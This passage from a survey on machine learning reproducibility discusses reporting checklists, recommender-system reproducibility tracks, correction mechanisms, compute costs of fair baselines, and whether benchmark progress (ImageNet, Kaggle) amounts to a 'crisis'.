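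None of the 19 items concerns the quality of the baselines or whether they were tuned as much as the new method. Researchers who tried fifty settings for their own model and one for the baseline could truthfully answer yes to every item, as long as they reported both numbers. Reporting them would still be a large improvement on leaving them out, since a reader who knew what to look for could see the problem.

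### Shared frameworks and REFORMS

Recommender researchers have tried to make fair comparisons easier by building shared evaluation frameworks. RecBole, for example, contains many recommenders, loads standard datasets and scores every model with the same program. A researcher adds a new model, picks a data split and a search range, and runs the same procedure for every method. This removes many of the differences that made the papers in the 2019 study impossible to compare, such as different list lengths or definitions of NDCG. Said and Bellogín report that the RecSys reproducibility track has stressed frameworks and datasets curated by the community in its recent calls for papers.

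Frameworks also spread mistakes. RecBole's version of BERT4Rec, for example, scored little more than a third of what Petrov and Macdonald's own version did, so a researcher who used the library in good faith would have compared a new model against a baseline that was far too weak. RecBole's maintainers would need to check each reimplementation against the original code before anyone could rely on it. A framework also does not determine which hyperparameter ranges to search, and the film-rating papers went wrong partly because their searches seem to have covered the wrong ranges.

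REFORMS is a checklist for research that uses machine learning to study something else, such as disease or war. According to *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, 19 researchers from computer science, the social sciences and biomedicine agreed on its 32 items, which cover data leakage, evaluation design and uncertainty. It targets the errors Kapoor and Narayanan had catalogued, so it covers the validity of an analysis in more depth than a form about code and hardware does. That doesn't mean it prevents them. Momeni and colleagues point out that most studies of checklists measure how well authors report their work, not whether anyone can reproduce it.

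### The NeurIPS programme of 2019

The best-known reform began at NeurIPS in 2019 and had three parts. Under a new code policy, the organisers expected, but did not require, code for accepted papers that introduced a new algorithm, and only by the deadline for the final version. Authors also had to fill in a reproducibility checklist at submission and again after acceptance. Finally, volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers as part of a challenge.

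Pineau and colleagues compare the results with those of two other conferences.

| Conference | Policy on code | Papers with code at submission | Papers with code in final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may submit it | not given | under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Highly encouraged | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected, not required | 40% | 74.4% |

The share of NeurIPS papers with code rose sharply in one year, from under half to almost three-quarters. But ICML reached 67% the same year with a softer policy, so some of the rise at NeurIPS would probably have happened anyway. The figures also depend partly on authors' own reports, and reviewers confirmed only 71.5% of the claims to have provided code at submission.

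On the checklist, researchers said that they had clearly defined their reported statistics in 87% of submissions, yet they answered that error bars did not apply in 36%. Only about 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical, so many of those 36% must have contained experiments. Among reviewers, 34% found the checklist answers useful for judging the paper.

In the challenge, participants from 73 institutions signed up to reproduce 173 papers, or about 12% of those accepted. Many of the participants were students doing a course project. Reviewers assessed 84 of the resulting reports, and the journal *ReScience* published a small selection. Pineau and colleagues gave no overall reproducibility score because they thought a single score was too coarse to summarize what most such studies find.

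They acknowledged having no conclusive evidence that any of the three parts had improved the quality of papers. They also listed questions they could not answer, such as how accurately authors had filled in the checklist.

### Did the checklists change anything?

Magnusson and colleagues examined 10,405 responses to the NLP checklist from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. They compared the answers for accepted papers with Dodge and colleagues' manual checks of 50 papers from 2018. Reporting had increased on eight of the ten comparable items. After that, the answers hardly changed from one conference to the next.

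The comparison probably overstates the checklist's effect, because the 2018 figures come from people who read the papers, while the later ones come from authors' own answers. Authors said they linked to code in about 46% of submissions. Magnusson and colleagues estimate that the true share was about a third if these authors overstated as much as those at NeurIPS did. Reviewers rated submissions with code as more reproducible, but conferences accepted papers with and without code at nearly the same rate, so authors had little to gain from sharing it.

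Coakley and colleagues used 56,800 papers from 2014 to 2024 to track seven things a paper can document, such as code, data splits and hardware, at each of five conferences. For each of the 35 combinations, they fitted one straight line to the years before the conference introduced its checklist and another to the years after. If checklists sped up improvements in documentation, the second line should usually be steeper. It was steeper in 15 of the 35 cases, fewer than expected by chance (p = 0.84).

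Most of the improvement began before the checklists and would probably have continued without them. The figures for NeurIPS, which has used a checklist longest, are less discouraging.

| NeurIPS papers that document | Change per year, 2014–2018 (points) | Change per year, 2019–2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Open code | +5.0 | +4.9 |
| Open datasets | +2.8 | +1.6 |
| Dataset splits | +0.3 | +2.1 |
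| Hardware | +0.8 | +11.7 |
| Software versions | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| Experiment setup | −0.8 | +3.1 |
| Pseudocode | −0.9 | +0.6 |

Five of the seven lines became steeper there, compared with ten of 28 at the other four conferences. Code sharing, the most important item, rose by about five points a year both before and after the change. Hardware reporting shows the clearest sign of an effect, since it rose faster after the change at all five conferences. Asking authors a specific question they can answer in one sentence does seem to work, although the model of a graphics card is among the less useful facts about a comparison.

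The test would also miss a one-time jump that lasted. If code sharing was growing by five points a year, jumped by ten in the year of the checklist, and then went back to growing by five, the two lines would have the same slope. Other weaknesses make the result less certain in either direction. ICML introduced its checklist in 2023, so its second line rests on two years of data, and ICLR has only an optional statement. The use of open datasets could hardly keep growing at the same rate once nine in ten papers used them.

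None of the seven items measures baselines or tuning budgets, so even clear success on all of them would not have shown whether claimed improvements had become more reliable. A check of the code is less encouraging than the forms. AuditOwl found code for every traced result in only 8% of its sample from NeurIPS 2025.

Some authors treat the forms as a box-ticking exercise. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 73,922 answers from EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference that published the checklists of all its accepted papers. The current form covers ethics as well as reproducibility. In the main track, 281 papers (15.5%) had contradictory answers, such as saying that no artifacts were used or created and then that they were documented. Authors had to explain each "no" answer, and 44.9% of those explanations were empty or at most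 ten words long.

Word count is a crude measure, because "Not applicable to our work" may be a complete and honest answer. The contradictions are better evidence of carelessness, although a confusing form could cause some of them. Magnusson and colleagues had found that submissions with more yes answers were generally accepted more often, but those with yes on every item were accepted less often than this trend predicted, perhaps because their authors had not considered each item. Magnusson's team recommended publishing the answers to make authors more accountable. EMNLP did so, but Jinnath and Zhao's results suggest that publication alone is not enough to ensure careful answers.

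The forms also have little force. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), a paper on coding agents, includes a completed NeurIPS checklist that answers no to the question about open data and code. The NeurIPS guidelines allow this, and reviewers cannot reject a paper just for leaving out code unless the code is central to its contribution.

One conference has gone further and used AI agents to rerun submitted code. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reports that the agents reran code for 74 figures and 59 tables, and people compared the figures. The agents spent 6.34 hours running commands in the first round, and the organisers raised the remaining problems with the teams behind ten papers. Reviewers judged every plot a good match when the experiment finished within the computing budget. The venue is small and its experiments apparently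 needed little computing, but the audit got problems fixed before publication, which a checklist can't guarantee.

### The reproducibility track at RecSys

RecSys, where the 2019 study appeared, opened a track for reproducibility papers the following year. According to Said and Bellogín's survey, the track started slowly, accepting two papers in 2020 and three each in 2021 and 2022. It then accepted seven in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 22 in 2025.

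The growth came after the organisers widened the scope in 2023 to include new datasets and software, evaluation methods, and surveys or reflections on practice. According to the survey's table, seven of the eight papers from the first three years reproduced a particular earlier paper, but only eight of the 21 from 2023 and 2024 did. For 2026 the organisers narrowed the track again to reproducibility studies and resources such as datasets and software. They also now expect a study to offer new insight beyond rerunning an old experiment, and to document its hardware and software.

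This last expectation keeps out trivial reruns, but it also makes useful confirmations that a widely used result holds harder to publish.

Said and Bellogín conclude that the track has improved transparency and documentation but has done little to broaden the field's methods. Its papers rely on the same few datasets, metrics and algorithms as the research they examine. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, since reproducing a MovieLens result requires MovieLens. But it means the track can identify a badly tuned baseline on a familiar dataset while providing little evidence about whether the familiar datasets are any good.

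The track has produced some of the strongest evidence on recommenders, including the Google team's retest of NCF, the two replications of BERT4Rec and GRU4Rec, and Shehzad and Jannach's study of tuning. Nobody has shown that it changed what researchers who propose new methods do. The intent-aware and diffusion recommenders that performed worse than simpler methods mostly came out after the track opened.

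### Publishing a correction

Journals can publish errata or retract an article, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the largest machine learning conferences generally have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper and no way to attach a correction to one. Critics instead write blog posts and social media threads, which independent experts don't check and readers of the original paper may never see. One critique in the online journal *Distill* has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises.

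Many attempts to reproduce a paper are recorded only as complaints on its code page. Li and colleagues searched the public code pages of 12,686 conference papers and found 7,553 reports of reproducibility problems, about 1,149 papers. Many of the reports concerned a few popular projects, so a paper with no reports may simply be one that nobody tried to run.

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge now offers a more formal place to publish reproductions. It grew out of the volunteer challenge at ICLR in 2018. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the organisers found that people would put in serious effort only if they could get a recognised publication, because a reproduction proposes no new method and beats no record. In 2023 they moved the challenge's papers to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, an established journal, and in 2025 they held a conference at Princeton. In 2026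 the challenge became an official track of NeurIPS, the first time a major machine learning conference had given it a track.

Papers must first pass the journal's ordinary review, and the organisers then check that they suit the track. The organisers state that a careful failure to reproduce a result is worth as much as a confirmation. The website of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) lists 16 accepted papers. Two of them examine the same fairness method, and another two examine the same work on interpreting neural networks, so the track covers even fewer original papers than its size suggests. NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025. The track matters as a signal to young researchers that such work counts, but it can check only a tiny fraction of the literature.

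Schaeffer and colleagues propose a broader "Refutations and Critiques" track, which would also accept critiques of papers whose numbers reproduce but whose claims are misleading. Including these is right, because a comparison with an untuned baseline can be reproducible and still mislead. The criticised researchers would take part in the review. The track could become a place for settling scores, and independent review with a right of reply would reduce that risk without removing it. The existing track already overlaps with the proposal. Its 16 papers include one co-written by three of the proposal's proponents, which criticises min-p, a method for choosing a language model's next word, and won an outstanding paper award.

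López-Moreno and colleagues propose attaching reproducibility checks to the original article. Any independent group could submit a report to the journal or proceedings, and after peer review the article would carry a badge modelled on ACM's for reproduced or replicated results. Having an AI agent translate the original code into another language would not be enough for the replication badge. The team wants publishers to keep these records because outside platforms can disappear. Papers with Code, a widely used site linking papers to code and scores, disappeared in mid-2025, and some of its records are lost.

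The badges would reward young researchers for useful work and put the evidence where readers look. But partial reproductions would not earn a badge, so readers could not distinguish a paper nobody had tried to reproduce from one that three groups had partly reproduced. Like ACM's badges, they also would not require anyone to check whether the paper's comparison was fair.

### Checking results when the code stays private

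Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet doubt that conferences will ever get code for every paper. In their *Position* paper on verifiability, they counted accepted papers with public code at five machine learning and computer vision conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found that the share fell at all five in 2025. The long rise in sharing may therefore have stopped after 2024, when Coakley's data end. The *Position* paper also reports that papers with code get more than twice as many citations on average, though better papers may also be more likely to come with code.

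One proposal is for two checks that authors can pass without releasing their code. In the first, authors submit their experiment logs, the files that record the loss and scores during training, and reviewers compare them with the paper. In the second, authors submit the model's outputs and the scoring program in an online notebook, which a reviewer runs to see whether it gives the published score. Five experienced reviewers tried this on two examples, a short script that took them about five minutes and a long one that took between 45 minutes and an hour.

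The second check would have exposed MCRec's NDCG formula to any reviewer who read the scoring program. Neither check would catch leakage, and the three researchers who proposed them acknowledge that the outputs could be forged. The logs could also help with the baseline problem if conferences asked for a record of every setting tried for every method. The proposal does not require this, and it makes logs optional for experiments that test which parts of a method matter.

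### The cost of higher standards

Some readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's drafts objected that the field might progress faster with quick, untidy papers than with slow, careful ones. An influential 2012 paper on image recognition introduced several techniques at once without testing them separately, and several later turned out to be unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt accept that waiting for those tests might not have been worthwhile, because the gain was so large and the experiments so expensive, but they reply that in many cases the extra work takes only a few days. The objection is strongest for breakthroughs such as BERT, which other teams soon confirmed by using them. A paper that claims a gain of one or two percent still needs careful tests, because the gain may not be real.

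Computing power is a harder problem, because the same rules can take a small university group much longer to follow than a company. Suppose a paper compares a new method with six baselines on three datasets, tries 50 settings for each method on each dataset, and then runs each winner with five seeds. That takes 7 × 3 × 50 = 1,050 tuning runs and 105 final ones. At one hour per run, a group with one graphics processor would need 48 days, while a company with a hundred could finish in half a day.

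Conferences could therefore do harm by demanding a fixed number of trials or seeds. They could instead ask for equal effort on each method and an honest report of that effort. A group with only enough compute for five trials per method can run those and limit its claim to that budget, which Dodge's curves show is still a meaningful result. Of the four requirements, strong simple baselines usually take the least compute. In the longer 2019 study, EASE^R trained in seconds and NeuMF in hours, so a group with one processor can nearly always run the baseline most likely to outperform its new method.

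## Is "crisis" the right word?

"Crisis" fairly describes the state of papers claiming that one method beats another, but not machine learning as a whole, because progress on the field's main benchmarks has survived careful checks. Most people who argue about the word accept roughly the same facts but disagree about whether to judge individual papers, the methods they propose or the whole field.

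### The pressure to win

In search, recommenders, forecasting and several other subfields, researchers have found gains that disappear on closer examination, and search researchers were complaining about the problem by 2009. The rules of publishing can explain this pattern, which has lasted too long to be the fault of a few careless authors. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new algorithm depends largely on whether it beats the best known result on a benchmark.

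Publishing only improvements favours flattering comparisons even when everybody is honest. Suppose 20 groups each test an idea that is no better than the old method, and four of them happen to run the old method badly. Those four see a gain and publish, while the other 16 see none and move on. All four published papers are then wrong, even though most of the groups made no mistake.

Cremonesi and Jannach (2021), two of the three researchers behind the 2019 recommender study, blame the research system in *Progress in recommender systems research: Crisis? What crisis?* Authors gain little by preparing their code for strangers. Young researchers often do the programming and may not know how easily test data can leak. Conferences receive thousands of submissions and struggle to find senior reviewers, while junior reviewers tend to look at the new model and take the evaluation for granted. Cremonesi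 and Jannach admit that some of this is speculation and that they have made such mistakes themselves.

The evidence about the papers themselves is firmer. More than 80% of the deep-learning recommender papers examined in the longer 2019 study used only other deep-learning methods as baselines. Where papers used the test set to decide when to stop training, they did so only for the new method. A leak that helps all methods equally may not change their ranking, but this one always favored the new method.

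They also show how researchers build on an idea that nobody has checked. At least three papers at IJCAI, a general AI conference, multiplied a user's embedding by an item's to make a grid of numbers, then ran an image-recognition network over the grid. Such networks look for patterns among neighbouring entries, which suits photos because neighbouring pixels are usually related. But the order of the numbers in an embedding is arbitrary, so neighbours in the grid have no special relationship. When Ferrari Dacrema and co-authors shuffled the order, accuracy did not change.

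Cremonesi and Jannach reject the word "crisis". For them, a crisis is a turning point at which researchers rethink their methods, and in 2021 they saw only comfortable stagnation.

### An unusually easy field to check

In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho sees the same field as a model for the rest of science. He credits its speed to three practices: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun, and running open contests with a public leaderboard. Together, these let a researcher rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it. He calls this "frictionless reproducibility" and contrasts it with the older practice of publishing some code and data and leaving readers to piece together the rest. He believes the advances of the 2010s in image recognition, language and game playing would have taken much longer without it.

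The comparison with other sciences supports Donoho. In *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, Jessica Hullman agrees that machine learning has paid more attention than social science to honest tests of prediction, such as held-out data. A machine learning researcher who doubts a result may only need to download some files to check it, whereas a psychologist has to recruit new participants.

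Donoho also thinks that open code makes papers' claims more modest. A paper only has to state what a particular program does on a particular public dataset, by a particular measure. He calls the resulting literature "simply, true" because it records programs that actually ran.

Donoho's argument is weakest here. A table with an untuned baseline meets his standard, since every number in it is true. But the abstract's claim that the new method outperforms the old one is false, because it is about the methods and not just two particular runs. Authors make that claim because conferences accept papers for it. Machine learning is also less open than his ideal, since many papers still come with only part of their code or none.

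One of his own examples suggests that contests matter more than shared files, at least for baselines. He lists the Netflix Prize among contests that fall short because teams did not have to share code. Yet its contestants kept improving plain matrix factorisation, while academics using the public MovieLens ratings left it badly tuned for years.

Donoho concedes that many random tweaks together can win a close contest by luck, and he relies on the research community to notice when this happens. He also concedes that most big company labs often don't share their models or data.

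Benjamin Recht, who had called for better experiments in the alchemy debate, shares this view and concludes that significance tests should not be required. In *metascience of pull requests* (2025), he quotes a commenter who thinks that machine learning papers have become advertisements for code, so readers can skip the long robustness checks, try the code and decide for themselves. Recht says he agrees with everything the commenter wrote. The only demand he would back is stronger norms of openness about code, data and models. This is his answer to Hullman, who had objected that critics of required significance tests offer no other way to bring claims into line with evidence.

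Recht seems right that systematic errors matter more than sampling errors. Data leaks and untuned baselines have misled people more than chance variation between random seeds, and significance tests would not have caught them. But people learn less from trying the code than he suggests. Someone who downloads a new recommender and finds that it works does not learn whether a tuned nearest-neighbour method would have worked better.

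### New photos for old benchmarks

If researchers were mostly fooling themselves, their gains should vanish on new data. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), using two benchmarks that thousands of people had worked with for almost a decade: ImageNet, a set of photos sorted by the kind of object they show, and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Researchers had repeatedly tuned their models against the same public test images.

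The team built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they used photos uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and paid online workers to check the labels. For CIFAR-10, two graduate students took the role of the original labellers. The team then ran old and new models on both the original and the new test sets.

| Model | Benchmark | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Rank, original → new |
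|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet | ImageNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| AlexNet (2012) | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |
| Best model | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 → 1 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 → 14 |
| Random features (older method) | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 → 31 |

Every model scored lower, by roughly 10 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the order barely changed. Chance can't explain drops that large, because with 10,000 images the margin of error is at most about one point. Overfitting to the old test images is also an unlikely cause. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to those images, so they should have lost more, but they lost less. On CIFAR-10 the scores fit a line:

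new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

A model that scores 90% on the old test scores 79.4% on the new one, and a model that scores 95% on the old test scores 87.9%, so a 5-point gain on the old images corresponds to an 8.5-point gain on the new ones. The team concluded that the new photos were slightly harder, and it could recover almost the original ImageNet scores by keeping only the easiest candidates.

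So a decade of progress in image recognition was real, but the results for the top models give less support to the claims of individual papers. PNASNet's 0.4-point lead over NASNet disappeared on the new images, and many papers claim gains of about that size.

Kaggle, a website for prediction competitions, offers a second test. Contestants submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the hidden data, while a separate part, used only once, decides the winners. Anyone who had merely adapted to the first part should drop in the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two rankings in over a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

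Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the Kaggle study, reviews later checks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. In one, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size, and trained the main image models on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that benchmark rankings are trustworthy, but that scores don't carry over even between similar datasets.

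### Do small academic datasets behave like ImageNet?

"Crisis" is probably not the right word, although test set size is only part of the reason. Some test sets are too small, and *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* reports that two widely used language datasets, MRPC and SST-2, can no longer measure progress among the best models. But CIFAR-10 is small compared with ImageNet, and its model rankings held up when retested.

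The bigger difference is who tuned the models. Recht and co-authors mostly used published models or the training commands that came with them, so nearly every model ran much as its developers intended. On Kaggle, all contestants tune their own entries. In the papers whose claims later failed, one team usually ran both its own method and the competing ones. The ImageNet and Kaggle studies show that reusing a test set does less harm than statisticians feared, but their designs could not have detected a neglected baseline.

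Academic subfields also often lack a single shared benchmark. Pruning researchers use many different datasets and networks, and recommender researchers split the same data in different ways. Recommender rankings are less stable too, since a different split can reorder the models. Even a shared dataset doesn't guarantee good rankings, as the five years of false progress on MovieLens 10M show.

Even the newest general benchmarks may lack ImageNet's stability. Hardt points out that developers train language models on unknown mixtures of web text, so a worse model may score higher because its training data included more of the test. Many benchmarks also combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can change the order of the best ones.

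### Does wide use weed out bad results?

Some defenders of the field would say that weak papers do little harm, because people adopt methods that work and forget the rest. BERT's success in search fits this argument well. Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, describe how this selection works when authors release no code. Others can use the method only if they can rebuild it from the paper, so each new user has also checked it independently.

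Released code weakens that filter. Raff and Farris's example is word2vec, a 2013 method that turns words into lists of numbers. Researchers used it widely, but always with the original code or direct translations of it, and according to Raff and Farris nobody had independently reproduced it from the paper. Six years passed before anyone publicly documented that the code and the paper describe different steps. Wide use had shown that word2vec was useful, but not that the paper described it correctly. Raff and Farris suggest, as an opinion, that the field would have been better off without the code. That seems like a large loss, since far fewer people would have had a useful tool.

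Donoho himself gives an awkward example: Seurat, a program for analysing gene activity in single cells, which spread until biologists felt obliged to use it. After studying its competitors, he concluded that it had become more popular than they were because it was easy to use and made attractive plots.

The field failed to filter out neural collaborative filtering (NCF), which became a standard baseline before later retests found that plain matrix factorisation did better. Use as a baseline is a poor check, because researchers comparing their own method with NCF don't need it to work well and have no reason to complain if it scores badly. Most of them also left out the older simple methods, so they could beat NCF for years without learning that those methods beat it too.

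The filter may still work for the many papers that nobody builds on. It works best when users would lose something if the method failed, and worst when a method is used mainly as a baseline for other methods to beat. Lipton and Steinhardt agree that the field corrects itself, but they think it does so through recurring arguments about standards. The history of NCF supports their view, because a team had to set out to check the method.

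### Is it worth running the same code again?

Drummond (2009), in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, argued against the movement for shared code. He used "replicability" to mean rerunning the original experiment, and thought it was not worth having because a second experiment supports a result more strongly the more it differs from the first.

His example is the speed of light. In the 1670s the astronomer Ole Rømer noticed that the timing of eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and explained this by light taking time to travel. Many contemporaries preferred other explanations, such as irregularities in the motion of Jupiter and its moons. James Bradley's work on small shifts in the apparent positions of stars convinced most scientists more than 50 years later. Repeating Rømer's observations exactly would not have ruled out the other explanations.

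In a 2009 online debate, Drummond used the example of a machine learning experiment supporting the idea that unlabelled examples can improve a classifier. He argued that rerunning the same program on the same data would add no support for the idea, while testing it with different algorithms and datasets would. He said a rerun could at most expose fraud, which he considered too rare to justify the extra work for authors and reviewers. Sören Sonnenburg, who supported sharing code, replied that he often had trouble getting even the same results.

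Drummond was right that matching numbers prove little. If a paper's baseline was neglected, rerunning the experiment reproduces the same misleading table. But he underestimated how much people learn from having the original data and code. The 2019 team used them to find SpectralCF's odd data split and MCRec's unusual scoring formula. Both problems could have occurred without fraud, and a completely different experiment would not have revealed either.

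His argument also fits general ideas better than the claims most papers make. A test on other data can't refute a claim to have beaten matrix factorisation on MovieLens. To check that claim, somebody has to tune matrix factorisation on MovieLens.

### Paper, method or field

The verdict on NCF depends on whether one judges the paper, the method or the broader idea. The paper's claim to beat existing methods did not hold up. The method does work, and on MovieLens it beat every nearest-neighbour method in the 2019 study. The broader idea of using neural networks for recommendation has had some successes, such as RecVAE on a larger MovieLens dataset. Critics who speak of a crisis mostly judge papers, whereas Drummond judges the idea behind an experiment and Donoho judges how fast a field moves.

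Whether "crisis" is the right word depends on the reader. Someone asking whether computers have become better at recognising images can trust the ImageNet record. Someone choosing a recommender, or a doctoral student looking for a method to improve, has to rely on individual papers, and for them the word fits. Donoho's approach also hides wasted effort, since a field can advance quickly while many of its researchers spend years improving on the wrong starting point.

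The comparison with psychology can also mislead. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) examines it because worries about machine learning had inspired analogies to the replication crisis in the social and medical sciences. When a psychology experiment fails to replicate, the effect may not exist, whereas a failed machine learning claim usually still leaves a working program that is no better than an older one. The analogy is closer when scientists use machine learning to study something else, as in the civil-war papers, where data leakage can produce a false conclusion about the world. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, by Kapoor and Narayanan, describes a crisis "brewing" in those fields.

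Cremonesi and Jannach use "crisis" to mean a turning point. In that sense, recommender research had still not reached a crisis when retests of intent-aware and diffusion models came out in 2025, because the newer papers they examined had repeated the old mistakes. The problem extends beyond recommenders. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, still describes such model comparisons as "often poorly done".
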